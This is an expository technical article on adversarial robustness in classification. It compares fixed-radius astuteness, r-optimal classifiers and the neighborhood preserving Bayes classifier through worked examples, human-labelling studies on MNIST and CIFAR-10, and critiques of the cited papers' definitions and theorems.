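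Raising r to reward more protection at C brings back the conflict between A and B, and when r is at least 1, every r-optimal classifier mislabels A. The closest pair of examples with opposite labels therefore limits the radius at which perfect astuteness is possible, even if all other examples are much farther apart.

### Four points in the plane

Chowdhury and Urner make a similar argument with four equally likely points, two on the left at (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1), and two on the right at (1, 0.9) and (1, 2). On each side, the higher point is labelled plus and the lower point minus. A classifier that predicts plus from height 1 upwards is Bayes optimal, and it is also r-optimal for any r below 0.1. On the right, however, its boundary is only 0.1 above the minus point, although the nearest plus point is 1.1 away. Chowdhury and Urner would prefer a classifier whose boundary is farther from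 this minus point, but both classifiers have the same astuteness at these radii.

The paper describes the preferred classifier as keeping its distance from (1, −0.1), which is not one of the four points in the example. That point is (1, 0.9) moved down by 1, so the paper probably mixes two versions of the example.

With the printed coordinates, raising the right half of the boundary to 1.45 puts it 0.55 from both right-hand points. This increases the minus point's robustness radius from 0.1 to 0.55 but reduces the plus point's from 1 to 0.55. Preferring the new classifier therefore means giving more weight to the point that was easier to attack.

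No single radius selects this classifier, because any radius large enough to require a wide margin on the right is too large for all the left-hand points to be classified robustly. At r = 0.3, its astuteness is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the flat boundary, but an r-optimal classifier reaches 0.75 by mislabelling one of the left-hand points.

### When the ball contains another class

Once the radius r reaches the full distance between two examples of opposite classes, each lies inside the other's ball. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, point out that a real example then counts as an attack on the other. In their illustration, examples of different classes lie at (1, 1) and (2, 1). At r = 1, the adversary can replace the first with the second, so a classifier that is robust at (1, 1) must mislabel the example at (2, 1).

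At r = 0.5 the two balls touch only at (1.5, 1), so the conflict almost disappears. But a classifier could also withstand changes of between 0.5 and 1 to an isolated example at (−2, 1), and astuteness at r = 0.5 doesn't measure whether it does. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers defeated image classifiers certified against small perturbations by using large ones that barely changed what the images showed.

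They also acknowledge Yang and colleagues' argument that the usual radii are too small to cause such conflicts. But Yang and colleagues compared only images in the datasets, and a ball can also contain an image from outside the dataset that people would assign to another class.

Astuteness requires a classifier to predict the original label throughout the ball, so a classifier fails on an example if it correctly recognises an image in the ball that belongs to a different class. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* suggests that requiring constant predictions may cause the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, similarly argue that whether a prediction should change depends on the process that generates the data.

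### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, study invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the correct label changes but the prediction does not. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A constant classifier is the extreme case, since its prediction is the same for every input.

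A less trivial case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This makes it robust to most small changes in brightness. But someone could turn a 1 into a 4 by drawing extra strokes in grey at a value of 0.49. People would see the 4, while the black-and-white image used by the classifier would stay the same.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested how often this happens within the radii researchers use for MNIST's handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to look more like that one, within a fixed limit. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image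 editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

| Permitted change | Method | Images that received a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0% |
| A limited number of pixels (about 25 on average) | program | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
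| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then ran these images through a classifier that other researchers had certified as at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the 100 images that the program had altered by up to 0.4, in line with its certificate. But it agreed with people on only 63% of them, because people now saw a different digit in many. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

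Training for robustness appears to make this problem worse. People gave new labels to some images altered by up to 0.3. An ordinary network agreed with 33% of those labels, while a network trained against attacks at that radius agreed with none. There were few such images, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the radius rose.

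The excessive invariance also extended beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on images altered by 0.3 or more. Ordinary robustness doesn't extend this far, since a network trained at 0.3 has very little of it at 0.4. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that leave a classifier's prediction the same, calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against them. The MNIST results suggest that such robustness can make a classifier more vulnerable to them, at least when the changes are somewhat larger than the training radius.

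### Why test data do not reveal the problem

A classifier can be robust at too large a radius and still have high test accuracy if the test set contains none of the inputs it gets wrong. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of such digits might not contain the images they altered.

They also construct a small example, simplified here. The correct label is the sign of one feature, whose value is 1/2 or −1/2. A second feature is 1 or −1 and is nearly unrelated to the label in general, matching it 50.5% of the time. But the dataset's creators removed unusual examples, and in the remaining data the second feature matches the label 99% of the time.

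At r = 0.99, a classifier that uses only the second feature has an astuteness of 99% on this dataset, because the adversary can reduce that feature from 1 to 0.01 but can't reverse its sign. The adversary can also change the first feature from 0.5 to −0.49, which reverses the correct label but not this classifier's prediction. A classifier that uses the first feature would correctly change its prediction, but its astuteness at this radius is 0. Maximising astuteness therefore selects the classifier that relies on a coincidental correlation in the dataset.

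Measuring the distances between examples would do little to reveal the problem, because about 98% of pairs with opposite labels are 2 apart when distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data made MNIST classifiers agree with people more often.

Classifiers can also be too invariant without any robust training. Jacobsen and colleagues study two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their classifier measures distance from the centre using only 490 coordinates, and it is almost perfectly accurate on random test points. But an adversary can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the other ten coordinates, and the prediction stays the same. Ordinary attacks succeed only on points from the outer sphere, so testing with them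 alone would miss the failures on the inner one.

### Do attacked photographs keep their labels?

MNIST radii are unusually large. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255, a change of up to 8 brightness levels in each colour value. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether images attacked within this limit still match their labels. Under AutoAttack, their best network classified 73.7% of the 10,000 test images correctly and misclassified the other 2,629. Three members of the team labelled these 2,629 attacked images and then the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the attacked images.

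The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or about 7% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

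If people labeled the remaining 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. This implies they correctly labeled about 64% of the images that fooled the network. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that a perfect score on this benchmark is impossible, even for people.

The exact figures are uncertain and could be too high or too low. All three raters belonged to the research team. Their accuracy on the attacked images was on average 25% lower than on the originals, which implies that they got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. Some of the 727 images may therefore have been unclear before the attack. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have produced more invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary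 ones, so the share of invalid images probably depends on which network the attack targets.

Later evidence at the same radius is weaker. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. This shows that changes of 8/255 can mislead people, but two selected images can't show how often it happens. Fort was also defending a method he had helped develop.

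Larger radii are harder to justify. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and note that some researchers have trained classifiers to resist changes of 32/255. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses a radius of 8/255 on most of its datasets because earlier papers did. It lowers the radius to 3/255 for a dataset of greyscale images to avoid changing their true labels, but still uses the same radius for every image in that dataset.

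### Norms and units

The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. On a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, changing every colour value by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white moves it by 1.73. An adversary limited to a Euclidean distance of 1.74 can therefore make either change, but one limited to 8/255 per value can make only the first.

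Neither norm matches human perception. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that is robust at this radius would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one that is robust only at a much smaller radius might misclassify the noisy photograph.

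A better distance would have to place every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is at least as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it and one labelled example of each class could classify new inputs perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

Units matter for the same reason. Suppose a classifier uses people's height and weight, and r = 1. The adversary can add a metre to someone's height if it is measured in metres, but only a centimetre if it is measured in centimetres. Two people with opposite labels who differ only by 10 centimetres in height therefore conflict only if height is in metres. Changing the unit can change the r-optimal classifier, even though the Bayes optimal prediction for each person stays the same.

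A fixed radius on a nonlinear scale can vary in the original units, so whether every input has the same radius depends on how the data are encoded. If income is encoded as its natural logarithm, a radius of 0.1 allows increases of up to about 10.5%, which is about 2,100 for an income of 20,000 and 21,000 for an income of 200,000.

### The case for a fixed radius

The strongest reason to use a fixed radius is that an attacker's power need not depend on where the classes lie. Someone who can alter every pixel of an image by 8 levels can do so whether or not the image resembles another class. On the three-point line, if an attacker can move any input by 2, giving up accuracy on A raises astuteness from 0.5 to 0.8. A score based on smaller attacks near A and B would favour the classifier that switches at 0.5, even though this attacker defeats it more often.

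This argument is sound if an altered input keeps its original label. A photograph may not keep its label, because the correct label depends on what the photograph shows. If someone alters a 3 until it is clearly a 5, the correct label becomes 5. But a payment with a stolen card is still fraud when the thief makes it look exactly like one of the owner's, because the label depends on who made the payment. Tramèr and colleagues assume that the input alone determines the correct label, so their objection applies to photographs but not to such payments.

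A common radius also makes results comparable. Jacobsen and colleagues, despite their criticisms, call robustness within a fixed norm "a useful benchmark task". Fort's paper shows why an agreed limit is useful. In 2024, a team including Tramèr reported an attack that reduced the accuracy of Fort's defence almost to zero. Fort found that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's altered image. The changes so grew from 8 levels to about 16, 24 and 31 over the first four rounds, and could reach 160.

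The attack's creators accepted the correction. The error was clear only because there was an agreed limit on the changes. When Fort kept the changes within 8 levels, he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. He tested a stronger version of the defence than the attack's creators had, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### What robust accuracy measures

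A classifier's astuteness at one radius limits how high its astuteness can be at larger radii, but not how low. If the correct label changes within the ball, astuteness is not the share of examples on which the classifier is right about every altered input.

The gap between these two quantities can be very large. If a classifier predicts the original label throughout a ball that contains an input of another class, the example counts toward astuteness even though the classifier is wrong about that input. The certified MNIST classifier has astuteness of at least 87% at r = 0.4, and the images altered by hand suggest that about 88% of balls contain a digit of another class. If so, the classifier is astute but wrong about some digit in the ball on at least 75% of examples, and the share on which it is right about every digit is at most 25%. The 88% estimate comes from only 50 images, but even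 a large sampling error would leave that share far below 87%.

On CIFAR-10, the known errors instead lower the network's score. Invalid images count as failures even when the network gives them the same new label that people do. Excluding them raises the score from 73.7% to 79.5%. But Bartoldson and colleagues examined only images that fooled the network. Some of the 7,371 images counted as successes may also lie within 8/255 of an image of another class. The network would mislabel that image, but AutoAttack would miss the error because it searches only for changes in the prediction.

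## How robust can a classifier be without losing accuracy?

A fixed radius requires the same amount of protection for every input, which may reduce accuracy. The alternative is to require the highest possible accuracy, then protect each input as much as that allows. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri propose the neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier to do this. On the support, it predicts the more probable label, as any Bayes optimal classifier does. At every other input, it predicts the label of the nearest support point.

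### The nearest-point rule

Let M₊ be the set of support points where η(x) is at least 1/2, and M₋ the set where it is below 1/2. The classifier predicts plus at x if

distance from x to M₊ ≤ distance from x to M₋,

and minus otherwise. On the three-point line, M₋ contains only A, at 0, while M₊ contains B, at 1, and C, at 9. The classifier therefore predicts minus below 0.5 and plus from 0.5 upwards.

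Chowdhury and Urner independently arrived at the same construction, which they call the canonical Bayes classifier, and they use its margin mass to compare the Bayes optimal and r-optimal classifiers. The score that Yang and colleagues built for r-separated data also leads to this classifier. The score's sign doesn't depend on r, so the classifier has an astuteness of 1 at every radius for which the data are r-separated.

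In Chowdhury and Urner's example with four points in the plane, the nearest-point rule produces the kind of boundary they wanted, where each side has the margin that its points allow. The boundary runs at height 1 on the left, climbs steeply near the middle, and continues at height 1.45 on the right.

The rule depends only on where data can occur and which label is more probable there. It does not depend on how probable the inputs are, so moving probability from C to A would leave the boundary at 0.5. It also needs no radius, and multiplying all distances by the same factor does not change the rule. But changing the units of a single coordinate can change which support point is nearest.

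If data can occur everywhere, as with normal distributions, there is nothing to extend and the neighborhood preserving classifier is simply the Bayes rule.

The definition also needs a condition that keeps the two sets from being completely interleaved. Suppose half the probability is spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1 and labeled minus, and the other half is spread over all the fractions in that interval and labeled plus. The Bayes optimal classifier is always right. But every input has fractions arbitrarily close to it, so its distance to M₊ is 0. The nearest-point rule therefore predicts plus everywhere and is right half the time. Requiring η to be continuous on the support rules out such cases. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Adaptive Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, includes this requirement, but the published version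 omits it.

### A region for each input

To measure the robustness of this classifier, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri replace the ball around each input x with a region V_x that depends on the data. If η(x) is above 1/2, V_x contains every input strictly closer to x than to any support point where η is 1/2 or less. If η(x) is below 1/2, the definition is the same with the labels swapped. If η(x) is exactly 1/2, V_x contains only x.

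| Point | Region V_x | Largest radius that V_x covers around x | Actual robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 (minus) | below 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B at 1 (plus) | above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C at 9 (plus) | above 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

The regions can be very different from balls. B's region is large only because it extends from 0.5 to infinity in the direction away from A. It contains all of C's region, although B is much easier to attack than C.

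V_C understates the robustness at C. The input 3 is outside V_C because it is closer to A than to C, but it is even closer to B, and the classifier labels it plus. The prediction at C stays constant down to 0.5. In general, V_x compares only x with the opposite class and leaves out the other support points that share x's label, which also affect the prediction.

Inputs with evenly split labels get no protection because neither prediction is better there. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri regard them as an edge case, but such inputs also shrink their neighbours' regions. If the three-point line had a rare fourth point at 5 with evenly split labels, V_C would begin at 7 instead of 4.5, even though the classifier would label the new point plus and still predict the same label from C down to 0.5.

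When labels are evenly split across a whole interval of inputs, the rule's boundary depends on how it breaks ties. Suppose again that inputs below 0 are always minus, inputs above 1 are always plus, and those in between are equally likely to be either. The rule assigns ties to plus, so the boundary is at 0. Swapping the names of the two labels would move it to 1. An r-optimal classifier with a small radius would instead switch wherever inputs in the interval are rarest. Chowdhury and Urner avoid this problem by assuming that inputs with evenly split labels have probability 0.

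### Why the classifier keeps the full Bayes accuracy

A classifier's astuteness over the regions V_x is the probability that, for a random example (x, y), it predicts y everywhere in V_x. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's first theorem is that the neighborhood preserving classifier's astuteness over these regions equals the Bayes optimal classifier's accuracy.

The proof is short. Take a support point x where plus is more probable, and any input x′ in V_x. Since x belongs to M₊,

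distance from x′ to M₊ ≤ distance from x′ to x < distance from x′ to M₋.

The first inequality holds because x is in M₊, and the second holds by the definition of V_x. The classifier therefore predicts plus at x′, and hence throughout V_x. The same argument with the labels swapped covers points where minus is more probable. Where the labels are equally probable, V_x contains only x. So whenever the Bayes prediction at x is correct, the classifier is correct throughout V_x. No classifier can have higher astuteness, because astuteness never exceeds accuracy and accuracy never exceeds the Bayes accuracy.

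The proof uses only the fact that every input in the region is closer to x than to the opposite class, so it also works for smaller regions. In the earlier version, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri let a user choose any region inside V_x for each input. The regions could be balls of radius 0.4 around A and B and a ball of radius 4 around C, or irregular shapes. The same neighborhood preserving classifier is optimal for all of these choices.

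### Can another accurate classifier be more robust?

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's second theorem applies to any classifier f whose astuteness over regions U_x equals the Bayes accuracy. As printed, its conclusion is that V_x is not a subset of U_x for at least one support point x. This is false when f is the neighborhood preserving classifier and U_x equals V_x everywhere. The sentence after the theorem gives the intended meaning, that V_x cannot be a strict subset of U_x at every point.

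With this correction, the theorem is true on the three-point line. V_A and V_B together cover every input except 0.5, so to have larger regions at both A and B, f would have to predict both minus and plus at 0.5.

The corrected theorem can still fail when, at every point x, V_x is smaller than the region around x where the prediction is constant. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, so an input at 0.6 is labeled plus 60% of the time. The neighborhood preserving classifier changes its prediction at 0.5. For x above 0.5, the prediction is constant down to 0.5, but V_x begins halfway between 0.5 and x. When x is 0.6, it begins at 0.55. Let U_x be all inputs from 0.5 upwards if x is at least 0.5, and all inputs below 0.5 otherwise. Then every V_x is a strict subset of U_x, and the astuteness over U_x still equals the Bayes accuracy of 0.75.

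This counterexample uses the same classifier and only credits it with more robustness. A weaker claim still holds if no inputs have evenly split labels. In that case, any input closer to the plus side than to the minus side belongs to V_x for some plus point x, and likewise for minus. A classifier that keeps the Bayes accuracy over all the regions V_x must therefore agree with the neighborhood preserving classifier everywhere except at inputs equally far from both sides.

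Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe their classifier as a local maximum, meaning that an equally accurate classifier can be more robust in some places but not everywhere. For example, switching labels at 0.25 on the three-point line raises B's robustness radius from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers A's to 0.25.

Being a local maximum in this sense is a weak reason to prefer a classifier, because even very fragile classifiers are local maxima. Consider the Bayes optimal classifier that predicts plus only at the two points 1 and 9, and let each input's region be the whole set of inputs with the same predicted label. No equally accurate classifier can enlarge all these regions, because any input added to the plus regions must be taken from A's region. Yet even the smallest change to B or C fools this classifier. The argument for the nearest-point rule must therefore be based on how far an adversary has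 to move an input to change the prediction.

### At least half the possible radius

The triangle inequality does give a distance guarantee for the rule. Assume that η is continuous on the support and never equals 1/2, and let d(x) be the distance from a support point x to the nearest support point with the opposite Bayes label. A classifier with Bayes accuracy must predict the opposite label at that point or arbitrarily close to it, so its robustness radius at x is at most d(x).

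The neighborhood preserving classifier has a robustness radius of at least d(x)/2. If an adversary moves x by less than d(x)/2, the altered input is more than d(x)/2 from every support point of the other side, so it is closer to x than to any of those points. At every input, the classifier therefore has at least half the largest radius possible for an equally accurate classifier. At C, the guaranteed radius is 4.5 and the actual radius is 8.5, while no classifier with perfect accuracy can have a radius above 9.

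No classifier that labels every input correctly can guarantee each one a robustness radius of more than half its distance to the nearest input with the opposite label. In Euclidean space, the prediction must change somewhere on the line segment between two oppositely labeled inputs, so their radii add up to at most the distance between them. If one input in the closest such pair has a radius of more than half that distance, the other has less than half. So no equally accurate classifier can have a minimum radius over the data greater than half the distance between that pair.

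The guarantee gives a lower bound on astuteness at any fixed radius as well:

astuteness at r ≥ Bayes accuracy − P[d(x) ≤ 2r].

At r = 2 on the three-point line, A and B each have a point with the opposite label within distance 4, but C doesn't. The astuteness is therefore at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and its actual value is also 0.5.

Beyond this guarantee, however, the nearest-point rule can waste protection. Suppose plus points lie at 0 and 5, and a minus point lies at 4. The neighborhood preserving classifier switches at 2 and at 4.5. Moving the first switch from 2 to 3.5 has the following effect:

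| Point | Radius with the switch at 2 | Radius with the switch at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plus) | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 (minus) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 (plus) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Against an adversary limited only by distance, the new classifier is more robust at the first point and no less robust at the others. The minus point was already 0.5 from the switch on its right, so the second switch would help this adversary only if it were closer than 0.5. The nearest-point rule is therefore not always the most robust choice at full accuracy against such an adversary. By Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's measure, however, the new classifier is less robust at the minus point, because that point's region no longer includes the stretch from 2 to 3.5.

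### Comparison at two radii

The three-point line shows how the neighborhood preserving classifier compares with the alternatives. A has probability 0.2, B has 0.3 and C has 0.5.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Astuteness at r = 0.4 | Astuteness at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Bayes optimal | 1 | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 or 0.5 |
| r-optimal for r = 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 0.5 |
| r-optimal for r = 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
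| Neighborhood preserving | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first row covers every way of labeling points outside the data, and the nearest-point rule is one that reaches the highest value in both columns. A classifier optimized for r = 0.4 also has perfect astuteness at that radius, but may be fragile at C against larger perturbations.

At r = 2, the neighborhood preserving classifier has lower astuteness than the r-optimal classifier because it labels both A and B correctly but is robust at neither. The r-optimal classifier gives up accuracy at A to be robust at B.

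At a radius between these two, the nearest-point rule can fall short of the highest possible astuteness. At r = 0.7, a classifier that switches at 0.25 is robust at B and C, so it reaches the maximum astuteness of 0.8 and keeps an accuracy of 1. The neighborhood preserving classifier switches halfway between A and B, which leaves both points within the adversary's reach and lowers astuteness to 0.5. Someone who knew the adversary's budget could therefore gain 0.3 in astuteness without losing accuracy. The rule misses this gain because it uses neither the budget nor the fact that B is more common than A.

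### When the classes touch

The two theorems do not guarantee protection over any minimum distance. If the classes touch, the regions V_x and the protection they provide shrink to nothing near the boundary. For example, with uniform inputs and η(x) = x, the region for the input 0.51 begins at 0.505, and an adversary who can move this input by slightly more than 0.01 can change the prediction.

For this distribution, the neighborhood preserving classifier has astuteness 3/4 − r − r² at radius r, for r up to 1/2. It succeeds only on inputs more than r from the boundary.

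| Radius r | Neighborhood preserving classifier | Highest possible astuteness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The classifier is also r-optimal up to a radius of about 0.207, because the two labels' densities are mirror images and the best switching point stays at 0.5. Above that radius, a constant classifier is better.

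Astuteness over the regions V_x is 0.75 whatever the adversary can do. It equals the Bayes accuracy by construction, so it can't be used to tell whether a problem is hard to protect. In an extreme case, the alternating stripes of width r from Zhang and colleagues, the neighborhood preserving classifier has an astuteness of 1 over its own regions and 0 at radius r. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's formulation has no trade-off between robustness and accuracy in the sense they claim, but only because the regions shrink wherever a trade-off would arise. They leave open whether another formulation could balance the two better for all kinds of data.

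A classifier with the Bayes accuracy can have a very small robustness radius even when the classes don't touch. Suppose we move a millionth of the probability on the three-point line from C to a minus at 8.9. To keep exactly the Bayes accuracy, a classifier has to label that point minus. The nearest-point rule then switches at 8.95, and the robustness radius at C drops from 8.5 to 0.05. At r = 0.4, the astuteness of the neighborhood preserving classifier falls from 1 to 0.5, while a classifier that ignores the new point loses only a millionth of the accuracy and has an astuteness of 0.999999.

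### Nearness and meaning

The regions V_x make sense only if an altered input should have the same label as the closest support point. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give the example of photographs of dogs, cats and aeroplanes. Dogs look more like cats than like aeroplanes, so the margin between dogs and aeroplanes should be wider than the one between dogs and cats. An altered photograph that is closer to a dog than to a cat should be labelled a dog.

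Pixel distances between images don't always support this reasoning. In the measurements by Yang and colleagues, every MNIST test digit differed from every training digit of another class by at least 0.812 in some pixel. Suppose the support consisted of the training digits and one test digit. Changing that test digit by at most 0.3 per pixel would leave it at least 0.512 from every digit of another class, so the nearest-point rule would keep its original label. But people gave different labels to more than a fifth of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered within this limit.

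Adapting the regions to the data therefore doesn't remove excessive invariance. The adapted regions contain no support points of another class, but they can still contain an altered digit that looks like another class without being close, pixel by pixel, to any example of it. If the true support included such digits, the rule would label them correctly, but the real distances between classes would then be much smaller than those in the dataset.

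### Which classifier suits which user?

The choice depends partly on how often attacks occur. If an adversary attacks a fraction p of inputs, chosen at random, and leaves the rest alone, a classifier is right with probability

(1 − p) × accuracy + p × astuteness.

If the adversary attacks a fraction p of inputs, expected accuracy at r = 2 on the three-point line is 1 − 0.5p for the neighborhood preserving classifier and 0.8 for the r-optimal one, so the neighborhood preserving classifier is better when p is below 40%. For the two normal distributions with means 2 and −2, 20% of examples labeled plus and r = 1, the neighborhood preserving classifier is the Bayes rule, and it is better when p is below about 30%.

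Someone who faces frequent attacks of a known size should prefer the r-optimal classifier, provided that altering an input doesn't change its correct label, just as a payment made with a stolen card is still fraudulent after its details are altered. In the example with three points on a line, the most accurate r-optimal classifier loses no accuracy at radii like 0.7.

The neighborhood preserving classifier suits someone who can't give up accuracy on ordinary inputs, or who doesn't know the adversary's budget and wants every input to have at least half the protection that full accuracy permits. It also suits someone who can't ignore a rare class, as the r-optimal classifier does with A. They still need to check the distances d(x), because half of a very small distance is little protection. An arbitrary Bayes optimal classifier is sufficient only when nobody alters the inputs.

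In practice, the user has only a sample from the distribution and must estimate either classifier from it. Nearest neighbor and kernel methods can converge to the neighborhood preserving classifier under suitable conditions. Chowdhury and Urner use the same construction to define a loss whose radius varies with the input.

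## What other objectives have been proposed?

The regions V_x are one alternative to a fixed radius. Other proposals choose the region differently, change the label the prediction must match, or allow a small share of failures within the ball.

### Radii that follow the distance between classes

Chowdhury and Urner define an adaptive robust loss, in which the radius varies by input. At an input x, it is the radius of the largest open ball around x on which the canonical Bayes classifier is constant. A classifier h succeeds on an example (x, y) if h(x) = y and h is constant on that ball.

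The canonical Bayes classifier succeeds whenever its prediction at x is right, so its adaptive robust loss equals the Bayes error, and no classifier can have a lower loss. On the three-point line, the canonical classifier switches from minus to plus at 0.5, so the required radius is 0.5 at A and B and 8.5 at C. Any classifier that predicts minus between −0.5 and 0.5 and plus between 0.5 and 17.5 is optimal.

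As with the regions V_x, inputs close to the boundary get almost no protection. The loss can also be large for a classifier whose boundary is only slightly off. Suppose inputs are uniform from 0 to 1, with minus below 0.5 and plus above. A classifier that switches from minus to plus at 0.501 has an ordinary error of 0.1%. But the required ball around every plus input extends down to 0.5, and this classifier predicts minus just above 0.5, so it fails on every plus example and its adaptive robust loss is 50%.

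This loss can't be computed from a sample because the canonical Bayes classifier is unknown, so Chowdhury and Urner use distances between sampled inputs instead. Let ρᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearest sampled input with a different label. A classifier succeeds on xᵢ if it gives the correct label throughout the open ball of radius cρᵢ around xᵢ, where c is a constant chosen by the user.

If c is at most 1/2, these requirements never conflict. Take two sampled inputs with different labels, a distance D apart. Neither ρᵢ nor ρⱼ can exceed D, so the radii satisfy

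cρᵢ + cρⱼ ≤ 2cD ≤ D.

The two open balls cannot share a point, because the triangle inequality would then put their centres less than D apart, which is a contradiction. With c = 0.6 on the three-point line, the balls around A and B both have radius 0.6 and overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. In Euclidean space, the closest pair of sampled inputs with different labels always conflicts when c exceeds 1/2, because their midpoint lies in both balls. Chowdhury and Urner suggest that a larger c might cause no conflicts for some data, but this could hold only in non-Euclidean spaces.

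The nearest neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the nearest sampled input, has zero loss on the sample for c up to 1/2, unless the same input occurs with two labels. This is the sample version of the guarantee that the canonical classifier achieves at least half the largest possible radius.

The sample version gives less protection. At c = 1/2, it requires a radius of 4.5 at C instead of 8.5. It also uses the observed labels instead of the more probable ones, so a single mislabelled example close to C could remove nearly all the protection there.

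Checking a whole ball is difficult, so Chowdhury and Urner test random points in it and add such points to the training data with the label of the ball's centre. A classifier can pass this test and still be wrong in a small part of the ball.

*A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two other training methods that use the network to help choose each example's radius. Max-margin adversarial training looks for the radius that maximises each example's margin, its distance from the decision boundary. Customized adversarial training adapts the radius to each example and adds label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability such as 0.9 for the correct label instead of 1. The amount of smoothing depends on the example's radius.

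Maximising the average margin can leave some examples vulnerable to small perturbations. Suppose a classifier on the three-point line has a single decision boundary, somewhere between A and B. Moving the boundary towards A reduces A's margin but adds the same amount to the margins of B and C, which together are four times as common as A. The average margin is therefore highest when the boundary is right next to A. If only the first 0.5 of each margin counted, the best boundary would again be at 0.5.

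### Regions that cannot overlap

Kim and colleagues let the adversary move an example only to inputs that lie in both its ball of radius r and its Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other example in the dataset. Since cells never overlap, one real example can never count as an attack on another.

The table compares the regions in which each objective requires a constant prediction on the three-point line.

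| Point | Fixed ball, r = 2 | Canonical Bayes ball | Ball with c = 1/2 | Voronoi cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 (minus) | −2 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| B at 1 (plus) | −1 to 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 5 |
| C at 9 (plus) | 7 to 11 | 0.5 to 17.5 | 4.5 to 13.5 | above 5 |

When r is less than half the smallest distance between any two examples, each ball lies inside its cell and the new score equals the astuteness on the dataset. As r grows without limit, the adversary can move each example anywhere in its cell. Kim and colleagues prove that the nearest neighbour classifier then has a perfect score, and that any other classifier with a perfect score agrees with it everywhere except on the boundaries between cells. They conclude that many defences trained at small radii are implicitly trained to match the predictions of a nearest neighbour classifier at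 points close to the training examples.

This result applies only to the examples that define the cells. If a training set contains A and C but not B, the nearest neighbour classifier switches at 4.5 and has a perfect score at every radius. But it predicts minus at 1, so even without an attack it misclassifies every new example at B, and these make up 30% of the data. Kim and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover generalization to new data.

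Even on the training data, the Voronoi-restricted score can be high for a classifier with a serious weakness, because a bad prediction at one location usually affects the score of only the nearest example. Suppose 1,000 examples labeled plus are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and a classifier predicts plus everywhere except in a tiny interval inside one cell. An adversary with r = 1 can move every example into that interval, so the astuteness is 0. The Voronoi-restricted score is 99.9%, because only one example's cell contains the interval.

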